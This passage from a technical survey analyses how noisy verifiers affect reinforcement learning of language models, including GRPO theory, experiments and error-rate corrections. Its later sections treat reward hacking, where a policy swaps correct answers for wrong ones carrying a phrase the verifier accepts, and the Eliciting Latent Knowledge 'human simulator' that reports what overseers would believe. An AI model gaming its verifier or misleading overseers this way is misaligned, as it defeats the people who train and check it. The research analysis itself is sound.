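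2. This difference lowers the log-odds at a rate proportional to w(1 − w), because training needs both kinds of answer to compare.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes *w* by w(1 − w) times as much.

Multiplying these together gives

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and *t* counts training steps. Everything on the right apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If *J* is zero, it has no tendency to rise or fall, though the luck of sampling makes it drift. If *J* is negative, it rises until the policy is always wrong. There is one exception: a policy that starts with no chance of a correct answer stays there, because it never produces one to reinforce.

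The same rule holds when a question has several correct answers and several wrong ones. When *J* is positive, the correct answer that was most likely at the start also displaces the other correct answers.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive *J* changes the speed of training but not its outcome ("rate, not fate"). They suggest that a verifier with *J* = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate is right for a policy at 50% accuracy if the two error rates are equal, but their equation doesn't give a constant slowdown. With the *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 verifier, getting from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Getting to 99% takes 3.3 times as many, and getting to 99.9% takes about nine times as many. As wrong answers become rare, most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes.

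### Testing the sign of J

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests, treated the result as the truth, and then flipped it at random at chosen error rates. The training used 10,239 problems, eight answers per problem and 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

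| *J* | *a* | *b* | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The runs were too short to test whether all verifiers with a positive *J* lead to the same final accuracy. With *J* = 0.7, the model made 73% of the clean run's gain, and with *J* = 0.3 it made 40% or 23%. A developer who can run only 1,410 steps would therefore get a less accurate model than with a clean verifier, even if longer training might have closed the gap.

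The two rows with *J* = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, although the gap is only about eight problems out of 594. Rad and colleagues connect the gap to their result that wrong answers eventually disappear faster when there are no false negatives. But that result predicts the opposite order, since the run without false negatives scored lower. Their equation does predict the observed order early in training. At 12.8% accuracy, the rewards vary much less when the only errors are false negatives, so the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast as when the only errors are false positives. The advantage reverses once accuracy passes 50%, so for the same *J*, a verifier that is too strict should do less harm than one that is too lenient on hard questions, but more on easy ones.

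The collapse in the last row was much faster than the equation suggests. With *J* = −0.1, accuracy should at first fall about 15 times more slowly than it rises with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A deteriorating model may write answers that exceed the length limit, which the training software gives zero reward. This would add false negatives and lower *J* further.

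### The pull of the starting model

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. The penalty is a weight *k* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Under the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(expected reward/*k*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

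With a noisy verifier, this multiplies the probability of a correct answer by exp((a + J)/k) and that of a wrong answer by exp(a/k). The *a* cancels from their ratio, so the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of

exp(J/k).

Suppose the starting model is right 30% of the time, which gives odds of 3 to 7, and the penalty weight *k* is 0.5. Training with a perfect verifier multiplies the odds by 7.39 and brings accuracy to 76%. Training with a verifier with *J* = 0.4 multiplies them by 2.23 and brings accuracy to 49%. More training doesn't close this gap, because 49% is the accuracy of the best policy under the penalised objective with that verifier. The noise has the same effect as raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.25 with a perfect verifier.

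The loss depends heavily on the penalty weight *k*. At *k* = 0.05, the verifier with *J* = 0.4 would still bring accuracy to 99.9%. The penalty also limits the damage from a misleading verifier. At *k* = 0.5 and *J* = −0.1, accuracy falls from 30% to 26% instead of to zero.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive the corresponding result for GRPO, which differs because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For the same starting accuracy and penalty weight, their formula gives a final accuracy of nearly 100% with a perfect verifier and 68% with one that has *a* = *b* = 0.3. They prove that, for any such penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy, but that it stays above the starting model's accuracy if *J* is positive.

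### Experiments that seem to disagree

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn from very noisy rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. They used no penalty for diverging from the starting model. When they reversed the reward for every answer to 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on half the questions, which makes *J* zero overall.

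On a question with reversed rewards, *J* is −1, so training pushes the model towards wrong answers. The run could succeed only because what the model learned on the other 60% of questions carried over.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that most of the improvement had little to do with checking answers. They rewarded the model just for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", and its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its answers grew too long to finish. Accuracy peaked 5.6 points higher with correct rewards and 1.8 points higher with noisy ones, so the noise may have removed about two-thirds of what the model could gain from knowing which answers were right. These estimates are rough because they compare peak scores.

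El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in some models. They flipped the reward for each answer separately and trained with Dr. GRPO for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table gives final accuracy in percent, before any correction. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. In every noisy run, *b* was 0.1 higher than *a*.

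| Model and test | Clean | *J* = 0.8 | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.5 | *J* = 0.3 | *J* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | – | 39.7 | – | 34.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.0 | – | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | – | 39.5 | – | 24.9 | – |

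The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with more noise, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how they trained their models. The theory predicts the same final accuracy only with unlimited training and no penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used a limited budget and a penalty, both of which should lower the accuracy of a noisy run. They also left out ratio clipping, which limits how far a batch of answers can raise or lower the probability of any one of them. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the accuracy of noisy training by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues stress that clipping steadies the updates but does not remove the bias in the rewards, which has to be corrected using the error rates.

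The effect of noise also depends on the model, but no model family is reliably robust. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, which they attribute to its weaker reasoning ability. Gupta and Joshi report that the same model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although *J* is 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning. In the table, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost very little, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points.

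Researchers also disagree about whether it is worse to flip the rewards for all of a question's answers or for single answers. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single answers hardly counts as noise, because it only makes the useful signal sparser. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Plesner and others that found single flips more harmful. Flipping the rewards for whole groups of answers at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. This could be because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group gives eight rewards of 1, and GRPO still makes no update. Flipping one answer's reward creates a difference that GRPO then reinforces.

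Noise can also hurt a model's performance outside the task it is trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected noise in mathematics training cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the idea that data quality is secondary to the choice of algorithm. But they studied wrong reference answers rather than random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. With such a reference, the verifier rejects every correct answer and consistently rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make. However, 16.4% of the supposed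 mistakes turned out to be correct, so an experiment that claims to train on 100% wrong labels may contain some useful ones.

### Gains from random rewards

If a verifier accepts answers at random, *J* is zero and the average update should be zero too. But *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects article by a contributor to the research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at least 15 points on MATH-500 when a University of Washington group trained it on random or otherwise broken rewards. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from random rewards at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest.

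One proposed cause is clipping, which limits how much training can change a word's probability in one round. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Falls stop at 20% for both words. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, so for likely words the limit blocks more of the falls than the rises, and training makes these words more likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics, and random rewards could strengthen this habit. Other models may have less useful habits to strengthen.

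A second explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and others that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

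Chen and others dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and they report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They think a strong model can improve under random rewards whether or not it has memorised the test.

Memorisation explains well why the gains shrink on newer problems, but not why random rewards change the model's answers. Something in the training has to make the memorised answers more likely, and clipping is one candidate, so both explanations could be partly right. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

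Random rewards don't help every Qwen model. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points at *J* = 0, and Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when Lv and colleagues reversed half its rewards. But the dispute weakens the evidence that models tolerate noise. The 72.02% result comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, so some of its improvement may not have depended on correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend training with random rewards for comparison, using more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

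## Which corrections repair noisy rewards in reinforcement learning?

Random verifier errors slow training and can lower the accuracy a model reaches on a fixed budget. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the rewards, much as an organiser can correct forecasters' scores, and this has raised accuracy in most published tests with random errors. But for a reward of 0 or 1, the standard corrections don't change the average direction of training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the error rates.

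### Rewards with more than two levels

Corrections are easiest to justify when a reward can take several values. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) describe the evaluator's errors with a *reward confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of observing each reward given the true reward.

Suppose an answer can deserve a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the evaluator gives 0 to 60% of the answers that deserve 1 but makes no other mistakes.

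| True reward | Read as 0 | Read as 0.5 | Read as 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A fully right answer receives an observed reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so it earns less on average than a half-right answer, and training favours the worse answer. The developer can fix this by replacing the observed rewards with values that make each answer's average reward equal its true reward. Observed rewards of 0 and 0.5 stay as they are, and the replacement *x* for an observed 1 must satisfy 0.6 × 0 + 0.4*x* = 1, so *x* = 2.5. The same matrix inversion corrects scores for forecasts with several outcomes.

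With only two reward levels, random errors can't reverse the order of the answers as long as *J* is positive, so a correction has less to repair.

### Backward and forward correction

Cai and colleagues adapt both corrections to a verifier that gives a reward *R* of 1 or 0. Backward correction replaces *R* with (R − a)/J. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. The averages are

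correct answer: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0,

the same as with a perfect verifier.

Forward correction works differently here than it does for forecasts. It sets each answer's weight in the policy gradient to *b* after an acceptance and *b* − 1 after a rejection. In the example, these are 0.2 and −0.8, and the averages are

correct answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0
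wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7.

On average, training lowers the probability of wrong answers and doesn't directly change the probability of correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, correct answers become more likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update is *J* times the update a perfect verifier would give. They recommend forward correction when *a* is hard to estimate, because it uses only *b* and doesn't divide by *J*.

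### What the corrections leave unchanged

In the example, backward correction turns *R* into *R*/0.7 − 0.143, and forward correction turns it into *R* − 0.8. Both subtract a constant, and backward correction also rescales the reward.

Subtracting a constant from every answer's weight doesn't change the average update. Raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of the others, so if every answer the policy might give gets the same weight, the effects cancel. Forward correction therefore has the same average update as the uncorrected reward, and the developer doesn't need to know *b* to get the direction right. Backward correction multiplies the average update by 1/J, which doesn't change the direction either. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a constant has no effect on the average gradient, but note that it can still affect training on small groups of answers,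 with clipping and a penalty.

Error rates that differ between questions can change the direction of the update. Suppose *J* is 0.9 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry. Without a correction, the same improvement in accuracy influences the update three times as much in algebra as in geometry. Backward correction removes this imbalance if the developer uses separate error rates for each subject. El Mansouri and colleagues allow for such differences in their theory but use one pair of rates for all questions in their experiments.

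When the rates are constant, a correction can still change three things. The first is step size. Dividing by *J* = 0.7 makes the average reward gradient 43% larger, but a developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate. The effect may be small in practice because both studies used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant makes little difference.

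Corrections can also change the amount of noise in the update. Dividing by *J* increases the signal and the noise by the same factor, while subtracting a constant can make the update more or less noisy. A rough measure of the noise is the average squared weight, which is smallest when the constant equals the average reward. For a policy that is right half the time, this measure is 0.37 with forward correction and 0.25 after subtracting the average reward. At 5% accuracy, the figures are 0.56 and 0.12. Forward correction should therefore make updates noisier early in training, when the policy is usually wrong.

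The third change is to the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dividing only the reward by *J* changes this balance in the same way as multiplying the penalty's weight by *J*, so a developer could get the same effect by choosing a smaller weight directly.

### How group normalisation cancels a correction

GRPO's group normalisation subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any correction applied before it.

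| Values given to GRPO | Accepted | Rejected | Mean | Standard deviation | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| Backward | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.55 | 0.433 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

Cai and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the normalisation when they apply a correction. For backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the *other* answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For forward correction, they use the weights *b* and *b* − 1 without subtracting anything.

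El Mansouri and colleagues mostly use Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. This removes the shift in backward correction, so only the division by *J* remains. They also tested a version of GRPO that divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have. To get this, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part caused by the verifier's errors,

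[p̂b(1 − b) + (1 − p̂)a(1 − a)]/J²,

where p̂ is the group's average corrected reward. They sampled only five answers per question, so this estimate is rough. It can even be negative, in which case they replace it with a small positive number.

### Gains with random flips

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random and gave backward correction the true flip rates. The table shows the percentage points that the correction added to Dr. GRPO's final accuracy, compared with training on the same noisy rewards without it.

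| Model and test | *J* = 0.8 | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.5 | *J* = 0.3 | *J* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | +0.7 | +1.8 | +4.7 | +6.1 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | +10.4 | +11.2 | +15.5 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | – | +3.6 | – | +4.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | – | +0.7 | – | +0.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | – | +5.7 | – | +6.7 | – |

Correction did better in all 16 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. But it often recovered only part of the performance lost to noise. At *J* = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points to noise and the correction restored 6.7.

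In three of five noisy runs, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction beat the same model trained on clean rewards, by as much as 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. The theory doesn't predict an improvement over clean rewards, because under it the corrected update equals the clean one on average, with added noise. The clean run may instead have scored low by chance or been badly tuned.

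El Mansouri and colleagues use a fixed random seed and report no spread between runs, but three of their comparisons happen to show how much scores can vary. In these, they applied backward correction before ordinary GRPO normalisation, which by their own analysis should give the same updates as no correction. The scores still differed by 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points. The largest difference, a drop, is better read as evidence that gains of two or three points could be chance, although they take it as evidence that correcting the mean alone isn't enough.

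It isn't clear why dividing by *J* would produce gains of 10 points or more. The penalty seems too weak to explain them. El Mansouri and colleagues used a penalty weight of *k* = 0.01, and at that weight the formula exp(*J*/*k*) for the best policy implies that even a verifier with *J* = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. That formula assumes unlimited training, so the penalty could still matter in a run of ten passes through the data. Their cap on the length of the gradient could also contribute, because it makes training more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. They don't report a run with uncorrected rewards and a smaller penalty weight, which would help to separate these explanations.

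In a short test of ratio clipping, which trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps, correction without clipping raised noisy accuracy by 5.6 to 6.7 points, about as much as ordinary PPO clipping alone. The two together raised it by 9.7 to 14.4 points. With very tight clipping, correction raised it by about a point at two noise levels and lowered it by 1.2 points at the third.

### Gains with reward models

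El Mansouri and colleagues also used reward models whose error rates they had to estimate. They held out 20% of the training data and made half of its correct answers wrong by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to code. For GSM8K, this gave 747 correct answers and 747 wrong ones. They then counted each reward model's mistakes on the held-out answers.

| Reward model and test | Estimated *a*, *b* | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
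|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 0.22, 0.32 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 0.22, 0.32 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 0.02, 0.39 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 0.02, 0.39 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS (programming) | 0.53, 0.23 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS (programming) | 0.53, 0.23 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6 | 8.7 |

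A wrong answer made by changing a number may be easier to detect than a mistake the policy makes in training, so the true value of *a* could be higher. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with Dr. GRPO, misestimating the rates only rescales the reward gradient, so such an error would be less serious than it sounds. For the same reason, their gains don't show that the estimated rates were accurate.

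### Rechecking rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate *b* during training. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 620. TinyV rechecks 62 of the rejections and overturns 10, which suggests about 100 wrong rejections in all. The estimate is then

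*b* = 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2.

Each new estimate gets a weight of 10% in a running average with the earlier ones, so the average adjusts as the policy's answers change. Rechecking takes little compute. One run needed 8,255 calls to TinyV, which overturned 27% of the rejections it checked.

The method assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes. In the example, if TinyV also wrongly accepted 5% of the 520 wrong answers, the estimate would rise to about 0.24. In forward correction, such an error changes only the constant the developer subtracts.

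The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The "rechecking" runs used TinyV's verdicts to restore rewards, without a gradient correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rechecking | Rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
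| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Forward correction beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Its advantage was less consistent when a model had eight attempts and needed only one correct answer, with two models gaining 1.3 and 2.9 points and the other two losing 0.2 and 0.9.

Cai and colleagues report much larger gains with artificial noise. In one test, the checker wrongly accepted 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while backward correction raised it to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%. In another test, with randomly flipped rewards, uncorrected training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7 to 50.0, while both corrections kept it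 above 60.

Knowing the error rates is probably not the only source of these gains, because the corrected runs also left out group normalisation. When the verifier wrongly accepts one of eight wrong answers, forward correction gives that answer a weight of +0.2, instead of GRPO's +2.65, and gives the other seven −0.8 each. If the verifier rejects all eight, forward correction makes them all less likely, whereas GRPO makes no update. This could encourage the model to try something else. Either difference could help without an accurate value of *b*.

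Cai and colleagues don't report an uncorrected run without normalisation, so we can't separate the effects of the two changes. Their sensitivity test suggests that the exact value of *b* matters little, since accuracy hardly changed when they ran forward correction with values from 0.1 to 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. They say this is because forward correction doesn't divide by *J*, but we would also expect it if the model didn't need the estimate.

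### Wrong answer keys

Both corrections assume that every wrong answer to a question has the same chance of acceptance, which isn't true if the reference answer is wrong. The verifier then rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference.

Suppose half the references are wrong, so that *b* is 0.5, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers overall. On a question with a wrong reference, backward correction gives the wrong reference answer 2.67 and the correct answer −0.67. Forward correction gives them 0.5 and −0.5. Training therefore still rewards the wrong answer under either correction, even though the average error rates are right.

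In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang tested forward correction after replacing half the references with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced. Even when given the true noise rates, the correction brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. Four other variants of GRPO did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean references.

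Wrong references are especially harmful when they match mistakes the model already tends to make, because the model produces those mistakes often enough for training to reinforce them. When every reference contained such a mistake, the model earned about 2.5 times as much reward during training as it did with correct references. A developer who knew which references were wrong could stop the damage, but could also fix or remove those references.

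Zhu and Kang found the same problem with ordinary human errors. Of the 600 training examples they examined from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 372 needed correction. One person proposed each repair and a second checked it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the repaired examples than on the originals. Models trained on the originals with forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the repaired examples, and for one model forward correction did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

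### Better verifiers and cleaner labels

Improving the verifier can bring gains about as large as those from forward correction with a real checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which TinyV rechecked every answer the rule-based checker rejected. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer. In another study, backing up a rule-based checker with a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. The verifier xVerify was far more accurate than the widely used Math-Verify program when tested on fixed answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

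Replacing a rule-based checker with a language-model judge can make training worse. In Cai and colleagues' results, training with the judge worked less well than training with the rules for all four models, and it left Llama-3.2-3B less accurate than before training. Their check of 500 answers to MATH-500 problems suggests why. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. These counts imply that the language-model verifier's *J* was below 0.04, however many of the 500 answers were correct. If the judge used in training was similar, its rewards carried almost no information about correctness.

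Developers can also combine a better verifier with a correction. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues compared a stronger checker based on Math-Verify with a method that used that checker only to recheck rejected answers and then applied forward correction. Average accuracy was 30.7% with the stronger checker alone and 33.5% with the combination. The two methods also differ in normalisation, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

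Cleaning the data doesn't always raise accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. But the faulty tests had raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on separate problems, so repairing them could recover little accuracy. A developer who can check only some of the questions could start with those where the verifier rewards a mistake the model makes often, since neither correction helps with those.

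## What happens when the evaluator's errors depend on the answer?

A policy gains nothing by preferring one wrong answer to another if the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, but it can gain if the error rates vary with the answer. Let a(x) be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer *x*, and b(x) the probability that it rejects a correct answer *x*. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected reward is a(x) for a wrong answer and 1 − b(x) for a correct one. It therefore depends on the answer itself as well as on whether the answer is correct, and it is highest for the answer the verifier is most likely to accept.

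The made-up verifier from earlier accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, and otherwise accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Suppose a developer uses it to train a model that starts out right 30% of the time, with the phrase in 1% of its wrong answers and none of its correct ones. Training includes a penalty of weight *k* for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the best policy for several values of *k*, calculated with the earlier formula for penalised training.

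| Penalty weight *k* | Average reward | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.277 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 71% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.906 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.915 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.978 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Weakening the penalty helps at first because most answers the verifier accepts are correct. As the penalty weakens further, wrong answers with the phrase replace correct ones because the verifier accepts those wrong answers slightly more often. The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward won't see that correct answers are being replaced.

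### The bias that *J* leaves out

An appendix by Cai and colleagues shows how such errors bias the policy gradient. Let *R* be the verifier's reward for a sampled answer and *g* the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability. The average update is the mean of *Rg*. Among answers that are all correct, or all wrong, this mean splits into two parts:

E[Rg | truth] = E[R | truth] E[g | truth] + Cov(R, g | truth).

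With random errors the covariance is zero, because once the truth is fixed, nothing about the answer helps to predict the verdict. Combining the correct and wrong answers, and using the fact that *g* averages to zero over all answers, gives

average update = J × (clean update) + p Cov(R, g | correct) + (1 − p) Cov(R, g | wrong),

where *J* comes from the policy's current average error rates. (Cai and colleagues write the covariance for the forward correction's weight, which differs from *R* only by a constant and so has the same covariance.)

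The last term pushes the policy towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts more often than other wrong answers. The middle term pushes it towards correct answers in forms that the verifier accepts more often, which is usually harmless. Neither forward nor backward correction removes these terms, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change a covariance, and dividing by *J* rescales the whole update, including the bias. Cai and colleagues recommend also improving the verifier when superficial features of an answer predict the verifier's verdict.

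Both corrections did well in their test with format-dependent errors, but only the false negative rate varied with the format. A hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number, selected the answers to be misjudged. A model can't learn which kinds of answer a hash will select, so the test contained no false positives that the model could exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against exploitable false positives.

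### Why an unbiased correction can reward a dishonest forecast

Corrected forecast scores can have a similar weakness. The version that Wessel and colleagues used for AI weather models has separate error rates for different reported probabilities. This version is unbiased but not proper. They state this without proof, but a short derivation shows why.

Let a(q) and b(q) be the error rates on occasions when forecasters report *q*, and let J(q) = 1 − a(q) − b(q). Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. Her report doesn't change the weather or the instrument, so the evaluator still says yes with probability r = a(p) + J(p)p. The score, however, corrects the verdict using the rates for *q*. The corrected label therefore averages

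m(q) = (r − a(q))/J(q),

and her expected Brier penalty is q² + m(q)(1 − 2q).

If she reports *p*, then m(p) = p and the penalty is p(1 − p), exactly what she would expect with a perfect evaluator. That is all unbiasedness requires. Propriety also requires that no other report does better, but the slope of the penalty at q = p is

m′(p)(1 − 2p),

which is generally not zero. She can then do better by moving her report a little in one direction.

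Suppose *a* is always 0.05 and *b*(*q*) = 0.3 − 0.2*q*, so the evaluator misses fewer events when forecasters are more confident that they will happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.160 for reporting 0.8 and 0.157 for reporting 0.76. The lower report makes the score treat more of the evaluator's "no" answers as mistakes. The gain is small, but more data wouldn't remove it.

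The same correction would be proper if the forecasts caused the errors. Suppose an observer reads the forecast before deciding whether it rained, and his error rates are a(q) and b(q) whatever the forecaster privately believes. Changing the report then changes the real and assumed error rates together, so m(q) = p for every q and honest reporting is best. An organiser therefore needs to know whether the forecasts cause the errors, but past records can look identical either way.

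### Predicting the human instead of the truth

A model fitted with a strictly proper rule learns to predict its labels. If it can tell when the labels will be wrong, predicting them well means reproducing the mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) explores this problem through an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave the cameras showing a convincing fake. The system may know this because it predicted the consequences of the thief's actions, but the people watching the screens don't. These people therefore train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using human judgements as the labels.

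The reporter might learn to say what the system knows, or it might become what the report calls a human simulator and predict what a person watching the screens would conclude. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and a fake picture fools them in 50. An honest reporter agrees with 950 labels, while a human simulator agrees with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the 50 mistakes were random, no reporter could predict them, and an honest reporter would do as well as any other. Removing the 50 bad labels would only make the two reporters tie in training, and they would still disagree about later cases that people can't judge.

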